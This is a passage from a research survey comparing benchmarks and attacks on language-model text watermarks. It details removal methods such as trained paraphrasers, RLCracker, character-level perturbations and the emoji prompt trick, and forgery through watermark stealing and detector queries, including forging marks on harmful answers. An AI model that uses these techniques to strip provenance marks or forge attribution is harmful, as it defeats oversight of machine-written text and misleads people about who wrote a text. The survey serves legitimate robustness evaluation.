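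Their four watermarks choose tokens in different ways. In the exponential method, by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, the key gives each candidate token a random number r between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the largest r<sup>1/p</sup>, where p is the token's probability. Over many random draws, each token is still chosen with probability p, but the chosen tokens tend to have high r, which the detector can check. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method takes its random numbers from a fixed secret sequence, and its detector looks for the best alignment between that sequence and the text. The other two are the green list and a method by Christ and colleagues that works on the bits of each token.

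On Llama 2 7B, the green list needed the fewest tokens, about 50 to 60 for a typical text, except at the model's most random setting, where the exponential method was slightly better. Because z grows with the square root of the text's length, raising the threshold from the 2% level to z = 4 would multiply the number of tokens needed by nearly four.

Piet and colleagues attacked about a third of their 296 texts by swapping words, adding typos and synonyms, changing capitals and contractions, and translating the texts into French or Russian and back. They plotted each attack by the share of the original quality it preserved and the share of texts the detector still caught. The score is twice the area under the boundary formed by the best attacks. It is 1 if nobody can remove the mark without destroying the text. A single attack that preserves 90% of the quality and leaves 40% of the marks detectable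 lowers the score to 0.5. Weaker attacks lie above the boundary and have no effect, so adding easy tests cannot raise this score as it could raise StirMark's average.

Piet and colleagues left paraphrasing, perhaps the strongest attack they tried, out of their score because it needs a large model, which may be expensive, hard to obtain or watermarked itself. They found that GPT-3.5 could remove the mark from almost 70% of texts even when a watermark had a perfect score of 1. In their detailed results for the two best watermarks, GPT-3.5 succeeded at least 60% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 50% for the best one. Their main ranking required a score of only 0.2 and then ordered the watermarks by the number of tokens needed, so it mainly ranks efficiency.

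Piet and colleagues call their score an upper bound on robustness against sophisticated attackers. They had in mind a cheating student who wants to save time, and they left out forgery, detector queries and attacks on the prompt. In one prompt attack, the student asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which defeats any watermark that depends on the preceding words.

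### Attacks in combination

In *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024) reused the 296 prompts from Mark My Words and added the emoji attack. They tested eight watermarks against 12 attacks, which gave 87 workable combinations. Three of the watermarks are added to finished text by swapping synonyms or using unusual space characters.

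Their robustness score for each attack is half detection and half quality. The quality half combines how good the text was before the attack with how much of that quality survived. If marked texts start with a quality of 0.8 and an attack removes every mark without harming the text, the watermark scores 0.45. If the attack also ruins the text, the score drops to 0.2, although nobody would use such an attack.

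The ordinary green list came first with an average of 0.52, yet its detector found only 3.5% of the texts after paraphrasing. The fixed list came last with 0.30. It scored 0.23 against attacks on finished text, so its quality figure there was at most 0.46, compared with roughly 0.8 for the ordinary list. Poor text probably explains more than half of the gap between the two lists.

The experiments with pairs of attacks are more informative. Replacing words with synonyms and then randomly editing others reduced detection of the ordinary green-list watermark to 24%. The order of the attacks also affected the quality of the text. Paraphrasing or translating a text after adding typos could improve it, because the paraphrasing or translation model corrected the typos. An attacker can therefore damage the watermark with crude edits and then repair the text, which testing each attack alone would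 not show.

*A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) also lists MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, among the notable benchmarks and tools. MarkLLM provides ready-made watermarks, along with tests of detection, basic robustness and text quality. According to Piet and colleagues, it tests each watermark only at the settings the user supplies, so badly chosen settings could make a good design look weak.

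### WaterPark

The largest of these suites is WaterPark, which includes 10 watermarks and 12 attacks. Liang, Wang and colleagues built it specifically to test removal (*Watermark under Fire*, 2024).

| | WaterBench | Mark My Words | Liu and colleagues | WaterPark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Removal attacks | none | 8 basic types, plus paraphrasing outside the score | 12, also in pairs | 12, some also in pairs |
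| Main models | Llama 2 7B, InternLM 7B | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | OPT 1.3B, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 14B |
| Text length | answers averaging 2 to 261 words | up to 1,024 tokens | up to 1,024 tokens | 1 to 200 tokens in a separate length test |
| Detector setting | detection fixed at 95% or 70%, z near 4 | 2% false positives | threshold of 0.95 | 1% false positives |
| Quality measure | task scores, GPT-4's preferences | grades from Llama 3 | grades from Llama 3 | similarity to the text before the attack |
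| Best results | V2 green list | ordinary green list | ordinary green list | fixed list, Kuditipudi |

For their main results, Liang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 summarise research papers. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate for seven of the ten watermarks. The paraphrasing attack uses Dipper, a model built to paraphrase text, set to change 40% of the wording.

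| Watermark | No attack | Swapped words | Typos | Paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed green list | 99 | 93 | 93 | 88 | 92 |
| Kuditipudi | 100 | 98 | 98 | 74 | 98 |
| Exponential | 100 | 98 | 96 | 56 | 67 |
| DiPmark | 98 | 89 | 92 | 78 | 58 |
| Ordinary green list | 99 | 43 | 22 | 49 | 22 |
| SynthID-Text | 100 | 42 | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| Unbiased watermark | 98 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 26 |

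Liang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to context. One edit can spoil two colours in the ordinary green list but only one in the fixed list. If an attacker changes 10% of tokens at random, 90% of the colours stay intact under a fixed list, compared with 81% if each colour also depends on the previous token and 66% if it depends on the previous three. The strength of each token's signal also matters, which is why the exponential method still caught 98% of texts with swapped words in these tests, even though it looked back three tokens.

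Liang and colleagues compared the ordinary list with the fixed one to isolate the effect of context, describing the two designs as differing in only one component. But the lists also differed in size by default, with the ordinary list holding a quarter of the vocabulary and the fixed list half. This size difference may explain part of the difference in robustness.

They also report that the ranking stayed consistent across models and datasets, but their tables show large exceptions. After back-translation, the detector for Kuditipudi's method found 98% of the marked texts from Qwen2.5, 15% from OPT and 1% from Llama 3. The Qwen2.5 texts were summaries and the others continued web pages, so it's unclear whether the model or the task caused the difference. Some of the figures may also be based on few texts. Ten of the fixed list's 14 results under attack on Qwen2.5 are multiples of 1/42, which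 would be an unlikely coincidence with a large sample.

The fixed list did well here but came last in Liu and colleagues' study, even though the two suites share most of their attacks. The models, settings and scores all differ. Because the two suites rank the two kinds of green list in opposite order, a buyer needs to check either ranking on the model they plan to use.

Pairs of attacks could again reduce detection much more than single attacks. Combining typos with word swaps lowered detection of the exponential method by 83 percentage points compared with a single attack, but lowered detection of the fixed-list method by only 8 points.

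### A second detector, and an attack that uses it

Liang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell watermarked texts from unwatermarked ones without using the key. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught between 97% and 99.9% of watermarked texts, depending on the watermark. After Dipper paraphrased the texts, RoBERTa helped most with the watermarks whose own detectors had failed. For every watermark, fewer than 7% of the paraphrased texts escaped both RoBERTa and the watermark's own detector.

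This apparently easy improvement could come from the classifier telling two models apart, without learning anything about the watermark. The marked training texts came from OPT 1.3B, a small and fairly old model, and the unmarked ones from ChatGPT. Testing the classifier on unmarked text from OPT would show whether it detects the watermark or just the model. Flagging a text whenever either detector responds could also raise the false-positive rate to as much as 2%.

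An attacker can also train such a detector. Liang and colleagues used theirs to guide changes to 500 marked texts, with up to 100 rounds of adjustments to each, and then ran the watermark's own detector on the results. For most watermarks, detection fell below 10%. Kuditipudi's method was more resistant, with 42% of its texts evading the general detector but not the watermark's own.

This is the only attack in WaterPark fitted to its target, and only loosely, since the attacker learns from marked samples but does not use the watermark's algorithm or query its detector. The attack also changed the texts drastically. They scored only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 for words shared with the originals, so some may no longer have been good substitutes. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no contact with the real detector, and they test every watermark in their main comparison against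 the same fixed attacks.

### The list that new watermarks reuse

Researchers who propose a new watermark often test it against a much shorter list of attacks: deleting words, inserting words, substituting synonyms, translating the text into another language and back, and paraphrasing. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) uses four of these, omitting back-translation, and calls them common attacks.

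The watermark hides an identifier so that a company can trace a text to a user or session. A secret codebook turns each 20-bit identifier into a 200-bit codeword, and each token carries one bit of the codeword. As in the green-list method, the previous token determines how the vocabulary is split. The model favours one half for a 0 and the other for a 1. To read the identifier, a program recovers the bits from the text and finds the codeword in the codebook that differs from them by the fewest insertions, deletions and changes. Without an attack, the program recovers 99.8% of the identifiers from 200-token texts.

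Each attack may affect 10% of the tokens, or about 20 in such a text. The deletion attack removes random words, and the insertion attack adds random entries from an English word list. Insertion was the harder test, but the program still recovered nearly 60% of the identifiers. However, a reader would notice 20 random dictionary words in a short product review, so few attackers would choose this method.

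For the paraphrasing attack, a large model rewrites one continuous stretch of about 20 tokens. This affects about 21 of the 200 bits, because outside the stretch only the next token's split changes. The same number of scattered substitutions affects about 38, because most of them also change the split for the following token. Changes in length can cause further errors, but this version of the program can allow for those. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that the watermark would survive a paraphrase of the whole text.

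Janas and colleagues exclude heavier paraphrasing. They argue that rewriting a whole short text comes close to writing a new one, and that an attacker with a model able to do this could instead generate a new text without a watermark. For a similar reason, Liang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks concentrate on attacks that need few resources.

The argument works when the attacker's model is as good as the watermarked one. But a weaker model may be able to reword an answer that it could not have produced. For example, a student could have a strong watermarked model solve a difficult problem and ask a smaller free model to rephrase the solution. Janas and colleagues tested the opposite case, using GPT-oss-120B to paraphrase text from the much smaller Llama 2 7B. By their reasoning, anyone with access to GPT-oss-120B would have no use for the watermarked text.

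The attack settings came from an earlier paper by Qu and colleagues, and the rival watermarks' scores are estimates from a graph in it. Reusing the settings makes the comparison possible, but it also keeps the earlier paper's 10% limit. The attack tests used only a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Without any attack, recovery of 24-bit identifiers at 200 tokens fell from 100% on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B to 91% on the instruction-trained version, which is closer to the chatbots people use.

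### How the text suites compare with StirMark

Like StirMark, the text suites cover common processing well. Typos, changed capitals, excerpts, small edits and translation are roughly what compression, cropping and scaling are for pictures, and much of this happens to text when nobody is trying to remove a watermark. Some of the tests were not originally attacks. Piet and colleagues took contractions, lower case and misspellings from HELM, a general benchmark for language models that used them to vary its prompts.

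The benchmarks test deliberate attackers much less. None of the four suites in the first table lets an attacker query the watermark's own detector, and none tests whether an attacker can forge a mark in human writing. WaterPark's trained detector comes closest to testing an attacker who learns, along with an experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the marked one. The imitation did not help the attacker, since the second model's texts carried the watermark more than 65% of the time.

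The text suites improve on StirMark in several other ways. Three of them measure the quality of the text after the attack, whereas StirMark's testers had to judge the attacked pictures by eye. Mark My Words and WaterPark set every detector to a common false-positive rate. WaterBench and Mark My Words prevent a designer from scoring better simply by making the mark stronger. Mark My Words also takes only about 40 minutes per watermark setting on one graphics card, and its core tests give the same results each time for a given key and random seed.

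Common tests also let researchers check each other's claims. UPV's designers had reported that their watermark, which uses a neural network as its detector, resisted paraphrasing better than the ordinary green list. In WaterPark's main test, UPV's detector found only 40% of unaltered watermarked texts and 8% of paraphrased ones.

The suites differ most from StirMark in how they treat the strongest general attack. StirMark counted its random distortion towards the score. The nearest equivalent for text is paraphrasing by a capable model, and Liang and colleagues reported their results for it separately from the main comparison, noting that such a powerful model might fall outside their threat model. They asked ChatGPT to paraphrase 100 detected texts from each watermark, and one round brought detection below 30% for every watermark.

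## How far do scores fall when the attack is fitted to the watermark?

Text benchmarks mostly run the same attacks on every watermark. Researchers defending image classifiers against adversarial examples once tested their defences in a similar way. They usually used an iterative attack, which computes the gradient (the direction in which to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely), takes a small step that way, and repeats. After this attack became the standard test, new defences appeared that seemed to withstand it.

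Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradient, some on purpose and some by accident. One kind cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Another made random changes, so the gradient differed between runs. These defences stopped the iterative attack from finding the classifier's mistakes without removing those mistakes.

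Athalye and colleagues then fitted an attack to each defence, for example by averaging over the random changes or by computing the gradient as if the clean-up step were missing. They kept to each paper's limit on changes to the picture. Accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. The other two of the nine defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

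Designers responded by testing with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen of the newer defences and still substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

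Athalye and colleagues had also listed five symptoms of a spoiled gradient and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the list as a fixed and sufficient test. According to a review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on adversarial examples still works as a defense, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over from one kind of attack to another.

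These attackers knew everything about the classifier except its random choices. Someone attacking a text watermark normally lacks the key, so we can't infer from the image results how far a watermark's score would fall. Three recent studies measured this directly. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) trained paraphrasing models to evade detection. In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same, knowing less about the algorithm but having samples of marked text. In *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed characters instead of rewording the text.

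| | Diaa and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 4, plus 3 in an appendix | 10 | 5 |
| What the attacker has | the algorithm, but no key, marked samples or detector | 100 marked texts, but no detector | either no detector, or up to 50,000 detector scores |
| Computing | under 7 GPU hours | about 2 to 6 GPU hours | under 30 seconds per text, after training an imitation detector |
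| Text length | up to 512 tokens | mainly 500 and 1,500 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Detector setting | 1% false positives | mostly a threshold of 4 | the designers' thresholds |
| Quality limit | none fixed; a language model grades the result | similarity in meaning above 0.7 | at most 10% of tokens changed in the main comparison |

### Robustness as something to optimise

Diaa and colleagues call a watermark (ε, δ)-robust if a rewrite has less than an ε chance of both evading the detector and keeping its quality above δ. To look for attacks that break this condition, they treat the paraphrasing model's parameters θ as something to tune:

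maximise over θ the average of V(x′) + Q(x, x′)

Here x is a marked text and x′ its rewrite. V is the detector's p-value, which is high when the rewrite shows little sign of a mark, and Q measures how well the rewrite preserves the original. The average covers many prompts and random keys. The attacker does not have the provider's key, but anyone who knows the algorithm can mark their own texts with new keys and see which rewrites escape detection. A paraphraser that succeeds across many random keys should also succeed with the provider's.

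Training cost less than $10. The table shows results against the exponential method on texts from Llama 3.1 70B, which is at least ten times the size of the open models the attacker trained. Llama 3 8B graded the quality.

| Attack | Still detected | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions, word swaps or synonyms | over 80% | |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 38.2% | |
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 13.9% | 0.837 |
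| Llama 2 7B, trained on Christ's method | 9.1% | 0.853 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on Kuditipudi's method | 2.4% | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the exponential method | 2.7% | 0.846 |

Most of the fall in detection happens before any training. With a suite limited to small edits, detection would have been above 80%, and adding GPT-3.5 as a paraphraser would have lowered it to 14%. With Llama 2, a weaker model, as the paraphraser, training lowered detection from 38% to below 10%.

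One of the paper's examples is a book report on *Don Quixote*, watermarked with a green list that holds half the vocabulary. The marked text has 463 green tokens and 41 red ones, for a z-score of 18.8. Rewriting it with untrained Llama 2 lowered the score to 4.5, still above a threshold of 4, while the trained version lowered it to −1.9. The trained model's rewrite was shorter, at 441 tokens against 502, but length explains little of the difference. A 441-token text with the untrained model's share of green tokens would still have scored 4.2.

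A rewrite could drop or change details and still get a good quality grade, because the grading model was given the prompt and the rewrite but not the marked text. In one published example, the trained model cut a comic story from 510 tokens to 297, leaving out the hero's cat and an attempt to bribe an editor's assistants with chocolates. The rewrite's detection score was about 3.7, so a detector would miss it at a threshold of 4 but catch it at a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

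Some of the mark survives the attack. When Diaa and colleagues let the detector flag 10% of unmarked texts, it flagged 20% of the attacked texts that carried the green-list mark and 23% of those that carried the exponential mark, about twice what chance would give. A provider could hardly accuse anyone on that basis, but the signal might be useful for estimating how much marked text is in a large collection.

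Making the mark stronger did little against the trained attacks either. Diaa and colleagues trained their attacks on a watermark that added 4 to each green logit, then tested them on one that added 8. The untrained paraphraser's success fell from 67% to 60%, but the trained ones stayed at 95% or above. The stronger setting also lowered the quality of the unattacked marked text from 0.95 to 0.71. These figures assume that the table's two column headings are swapped, as they appear to be, since the table otherwise gives unattacked marked text an evasion rate of 95%.

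### Does it help to keep the algorithm secret?

Keeping its choice of watermark secret helps a provider against these attacks only if an attack trained against one watermark is less successful against others. Diaa and colleagues trained a separate Llama 2 paraphraser for each of their four watermarks and tested each one on all four. Every paraphraser evaded the watermark it had trained on at least 96.6% of the time, and every other watermark at least 94.3% of the time. Judging by these minimums, secrecy reduced evasion by about two percentage points.

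The paraphraser trained only on the exponential method did slightly better on the four watermarks than one trained on all four. Its worst result was 97.0%, compared with 96.3%. This suggests that the models were not learning much about particular algorithms. The researchers found that a trained model changed more of the wording than an untrained one. All four watermarks put their signal in individual tokens, so more thorough rewording damages them all.

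In an appendix, Diaa and colleagues report similar results for SynthID-Text, the fixed green list and SIR, which ties its green list to the meaning of the preceding text. SIR and the ordinary green list did somewhat better. Against these two, GPT-4o was a reasonable alternative to the trained models, as it produced better text but evaded detection less than 90% of the time. These results do not show that the attack would transfer to a watermark that puts its signal somewhere other than in the tokens.

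The trained paraphrasers are public, so a benchmark could add one to its list of attacks. For these watermarks, that would close most of the gap between the fixed and fitted tests, so the gap exists mainly because the fixed tests lack such an attack. No single attack could have closed the gap for the image classifiers. Designers could also train their watermarks against the public paraphrasers, as Diaa and colleagues encourage, and the benchmark would then need a different paraphraser as a held-out test.

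The other two studies provide less evidence about secrecy. Huang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each watermark and did not test it on the others. Attackers trained on marked text from Llama 3.1 8B evaded two green-list watermarks in text from Qwen2.5 32B at least 94% of the time, but the watermarking algorithm and key were the same for both models.

### The adaptive robustness radius

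Huang and colleagues also propose a way to measure worst-case robustness. Let f be the detector's score, τ its threshold and d the distance in meaning between two texts. The adaptive robustness radius of a marked text X is

r*(X) = the largest ρ such that f(X′) > τ for every allowed rewrite X′ with d(X, X′) ≤ ρ

An allowed rewrite is any text that a given set of models can produce from a given set of prompts. The radius is the shortest distance from the original meaning at which an allowed rewrite escapes detection. Giving the attacker more models or prompts can shrink the radius but cannot increase it, for the same reason that adding attacks to a suite cannot raise its worst result. If one allowed rewrite escapes at distance d, the radius is at most d.

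Nobody can search every rewrite, so the researchers replace the radius with one they can calculate. They compare the probabilities with which the attacker and the watermarked model would produce each possible text, and measure the difference by a standard quantity called KL divergence, K. They also assume that the detector's score on marked text is sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve with variance σ². If μ is the average score before the attack, the average afterwards is at least

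μ − √(2σ²K)

and stays above the threshold as long as K is less than (μ − τ)² / 2σ².

In the earlier example of 200 tokens with an average of 150 green ones, μ is 7.07 and τ is 4. If the tokens are independent, σ² is about 0.9, and the guarantee covers attackers with K up to about 5.2, or 0.026 per token. An attacker who changed only the share of green tokens, from 75% to 64%, would have a K of 0.029 per token, which is just over that limit. The expected score at 64% is about 4, close to τ, so the bound is nearly exact for this kind of attacker.

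A real paraphrase changes much more than the colours of the tokens. It can put a sentence into an order the watermarked model would almost never have chosen, which makes K very large even if the meaning is the same, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Conversely, changing one digit in a date may hardly affect K but make the text wrong. The calculated radius therefore does not measure distance in meaning. It also concerns the average score, so some individual texts could escape detection even inside it. *RLCracker*, the version accepted at ICML 2026, says in its abstract only that better attacks can reduce the "approximated radius".

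The experiments do not depend on this approximation, because they count rewrites that escape detection. Each such rewrite puts an upper limit on the real radius for that text.

### How much did RLCracker's training add?

RLCracker rewards a paraphraser for preserving the meaning of the marked text and for choosing different words. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the rewrite and the rewrite scores above 0.7 on P-SP, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. In the best-known result, a model with 3 billion parameters succeeded 98.5% of the time against the fixed green list on texts of 1,500 tokens, while GPT-4o succeeded only 6.75% of the time.

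In that comparison, the models differed mostly in the quality of their rewrites. GPT-4o removed the mark from 92.8% of the texts, but its rewrites had an average P-SP of 0.58, so most of them failed the quality test. The trained model removed every mark, and its rewrites averaged 0.92. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues gave it a plain instruction, while RLCracker used an additional instruction that had already proved helpful.

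A fairer baseline is the same small model with the same instructions before training. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the ten watermarks. EWD and SWEET are green-list variants that account for how much choice the model has at each token, X-SIR is a multilingual version of SIR, and PF acts when the model picks a token.

| Watermark | 500 tokens: untrained | 500 tokens: trained | 1,500 tokens: untrained | 1,500 tokens: trained |
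|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWD | 75.5 | 93.3 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| SWEET | 83.0 | 95.3 | 35.5 | 71.5 |
| X-SIR | 78.5 | 89.8 | 45.3 | 66.5 |
| Fixed green list | 43.5 | 78.5 | 4.5 | 98.5 |
| Self-hashing green list | 84.5 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 77.0 |
| PF | 74.0 | 79.5 | 42.8 | 77.8 |

At 500 tokens, better instructions helped more than training did in several cases. On EWD, the untrained model succeeded 31.3% of the time with the plain instruction and 75.5% with the additional one, and training added another 18 points. Training lowered success by one or two points on SynthID-Text, UPV and SIR, three of the four watermarks not in the table. On the fourth, the ordinary green list, training raised success from 31.8% to 97.5%.

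Training the paraphraser helped far more on long texts. A longer text gives the detector more evidence, so the paraphraser has to remove the mark more evenly. A benchmark limited to texts of a few hundred tokens would have missed most of this difference.

Huang and colleagues trained RLCracker's attackers on texts marked with the same key that they used in the tests. Diaa and colleagues didn't give their attackers texts marked with the test key. This difference may be why RLCracker did so well against the fixed green list, which an attacker may be able to learn from marked texts. When Huang and colleagues trained on four keys at once, success fell by up to 5 points, but one of the four was again the test key. We still don't know how RLCracker would do against a key left out of its training.

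An appendix gives the trained model's success rate against the fixed list at 500 tokens as 89.8%, not 78.5%. Most of the green-list detectors used a threshold of 4, which is stricter than a 1% false-positive rate and so lets more rewrites escape detection. This does not affect comparisons within the study, but the study's rates cannot be compared directly with those of Diaa and colleagues.

The attack is also sensitive to three weights that balance its goals, and Huang and colleagues used different weights for different watermarks. When they compared settings for EWD, they measured how many marks each setting removed. An attacker without the detector could make this comparison only by marking texts with their own key, which requires knowing the algorithm.

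An independent test gave a more mixed result. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested RLCracker on watermarks that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. Under the loosest quality limit, RLCracker evaded detection more than 97% of the time, compared with 37% to 55% for ordinary paraphrasing by an LLM. But its rewrites had an average P-SP of about 0.78, against 0.96 for the ordinary paraphrases. In one setting, tightening the limit reduced RLCracker's success to about 1%, while ordinary paraphrasing stayed at 54%. Li and colleagues also found that ordinary paraphrasing was the strongest attack they compared at each of three quality limits.

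### Changing characters instead of words

Zhang and colleagues started from the way a detector splits text into tokens. A misspelling or an odd character inside a word can make the detector split that word into several tokens that the model didn't generate. With the ordinary green-list watermark, swapping a word spoils two scores, but changing a character can spoil about four.

The attacker could change 10 tokens in a text of 100. The table gives the percentage of marked texts from Llama 3 8B that the detector still found. The attacker chose words at random in the unguided tests and used an imitation of the detector to choose them in the guided test.

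| Watermark | Word swaps, unguided | Character changes, unguided | Character changes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed green list | 94 | 84 | 26 |
| SynthID-Text | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Ordinary green list | 86 | 77 | 58 |
| DiPmark | 28 | 19 | 10 |
| Unbiased watermark | 25 | 23 | 13 |

For the ordinary green list, the results of unguided attacks depend heavily on the threshold. A 100-token text needs 70 green tokens to reach the designers' threshold of 4, but only 62 to reach a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. After unguided character changes, the detector missed 23% of marked texts at the designers' threshold, but it could have missed no more than about 5% at a 1% false-positive rate. The 5% limit follows from the AUC, the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, which Zhang and colleagues report as 0.9996 after these changes. If a detector set to 1% false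 positives missed a share m of the marked texts, the AUC would be at least 0.01 × m below 1.

The same correction is not enough for DiPmark, whose AUC fell to 0.956. The main results give no AUC for the guided attack, so they don't show how often it would still succeed at a more lenient threshold.

Training the best version of the imitation detector took 50,000 queries to the real detector, which had to return a score each time, not just a yes or no. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker's queries as limited, but the limit applies to each text rather than to the total. At the 30 queries a day that the first BOWS contest originally allowed, collecting 50,000 would take more than four years. A provider could prevent this attack, though not the unguided one, by keeping the detector private.

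Character changes also leave visible damage. When fifteen people rated the quality of texts from 0 to 3, marked texts averaged 2.63, paraphrases 2.48, texts with character changes 2.24 and texts with swapped words 1.26.

A provider could clean up the text before running the detector, for instance with a spelling checker. Zhang and colleagues tested four such defences, each against a version of the guided attack adapted to it. Average evasion was between 63% and 70%, about the same as the 66% they report for the ordinary attack with no defence. They argue that some attack can always get around a fixed defence, but four examples do not prove this. They also don't report how the unadapted attack did against the defended detectors, so it is unknown how much cleaning up the text helps against an attacker who hasn't adapted to it.

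Guidance also changed the ranking. The fixed green list did best of the five against both unguided attacks, as it had in much of WaterPark. With guidance, it fell behind SynthID-Text and the ordinary green list, and the same happened on texts from the second model, OPT 1.3B. Similarly, in RLCracker's results on long texts, the fixed list was the hardest of the six watermarks in the table for the untrained model to remove and the easiest for the trained one. A buyer who relied on the unfitted attacks would have chosen the watermark that lost most once the attacker could learn from marked texts or detector scores.

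## What does a removal score leave out?

The fitted attacks described so far all aimed to make the detector miss a marked text. Attackers can have other aims, and Li and colleagues built MarkSec around that fact. Their taxonomy separates removing a mark, forging one, and stealing, which is the text literature's term for learning something about the hidden pattern. Stealing is usually preparation for removal or forgery. An attacker who has worked out part of a green list can steer a text away from the favoured words to hide its origin, or towards them to fake one. Li and colleagues therefore report attacks that need this preparation separately from attacks that only rewrite a marked text.

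A removal score doesn't measure whether an attacker can forge the watermark. If it counts only missed detections, it also leaves out the quality of the attacked text and what the attacker needed to produce it.

### Edits that change the meaning

A watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change a date or reverse a conclusion, as Pang, Hu and colleagues showed in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024).

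Such edits hardly affect the detector's score. In the earlier example of a 200-token passage with 150 green tokens, the score was 7.07. Changing three tokens can turn three green tokens red under a fixed green list, or six under the ordinary one. That lowers the score to 6.65 or 6.22, still well above the threshold of 4.

Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 change one or two words in marked texts from Llama 2 7B to make them false. The detector still found the green-list mark in 94% of the altered texts. The researchers read 100 of these and judged 92 to be both fluent and inaccurate. One example in Pang's plain-language summary, *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (2024), says people have used computers for 700 years instead of 70, and the change lowers the score only from 4.93 to 4.36. This kind of forgery requires one marked text and no knowledge of the key.

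Larger additions can pass too. Pang and colleagues found that an attacker could add offensive words amounting to more than 20% of a typical marked text's length before the detector lost the mark, and that more robust watermarks allowed more. The score also doesn't show where in a text the mark is. If someone adds 425 tokens of unmarked prose to the passage above, about half of them will be green by chance, and the expected score will be exactly 4. Two thirds of the text would then be someone else's work, and the detector would still report the mark about half the time.

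Removal benchmarks count all of these detections in the watermark's favour. That is reasonable if a teacher wants to know whether a chatbot wrote much of an essay, but not if a newspaper wants to prove that a company's chatbot produced a particular libel. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark cannot prove authenticity by itself. A digital signature could, because any change to the text invalidates it, but this also means that a single edit is enough to remove it.

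They suggest combining the two, and later designs have used more than one signal. *DualGuard* (2025) embeds two signals that agree in ordinary output and diverge where someone has inserted malicious content. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) also combines watermarks to detect tampering.

### Learning what the key favours

*RLSpoofer* (2026) points out that a forger who edits a real output has little freedom over what the text says. To put the mark on a text of their own, forgers need to know which tokens the key favours. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could learn this by prompting the marked model. The attacker knew the watermarking algorithm but had neither the detector nor any unmarked text from that model. Collecting 30,000 responses would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's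 prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 responses worked nearly as well.

The main target was the self-hashing green list, which earlier researchers had considered safe from forgery. With the detector's false-positive rate set to 0.1%, 80% to 86% of texts forged with Mistral 7B passed as watermarked and earned a quality score of at least 6.5 out of 10 from GPT-4. The forgeries succeeded about as often when they answered harmful requests, including requests the larger of the two watermarked models had always refused. A forger could therefore make it look as if that model had complied.

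A green list that depends on the previous three tokens was harder to forge, with success rates between 54% and 77%. Researchers had thought that a longer context involved a trade-off, making the key harder to learn but the mark easier to remove. Jovanović and colleagues found that learning about the key also helps an attacker remove the mark. On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, the paraphraser Dipper removed the self-hashing mark about 2% of the time by itself, but 82% when guided by the learned preferences. This watermark would have appeared very robust in a benchmark that ran only the unguided paraphraser.

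One common defence against forgery is to switch between several keys. When Pang and colleagues tested Jovanović's attack with 2.2 million marked tokens, forging succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three, and almost never against more than seven. But different keys favour different tokens, so their effects tend to cancel out over many answers to the same prompt, revealing roughly what the unmarked model would write. Pang and colleagues used this to remove the mark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with more than seven. A provider who tested only for forgery would therefore choose many keys, which would make removal easy.

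Access to detector scores helped attackers both remove and forge watermarks. Using about three queries per token, Pang and colleagues forged three kinds of watermark with success rates between 85% and 98%. Adding secret noise to the scores reduced the forging success rate to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy by only one percentage point. However, they didn't adapt the attack to the noise, and they concede that an attacker with many more queries could test several tokens at once. The noise was also less effective against removal than against forging.

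MarkSec includes a newer forging method, De-Mark, which has access to the marked model's token scores. Li and colleagues tested De-Mark on four versions of the green-list watermark, with 100 texts each. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries but only 56% to 80% of the genuine marked texts.

| Study | What the forger has | Forgeries that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | one marked text to edit | 94% accepted by the detector |
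| Pang and colleagues | detector scores, about three per token | 85–98% accepted |
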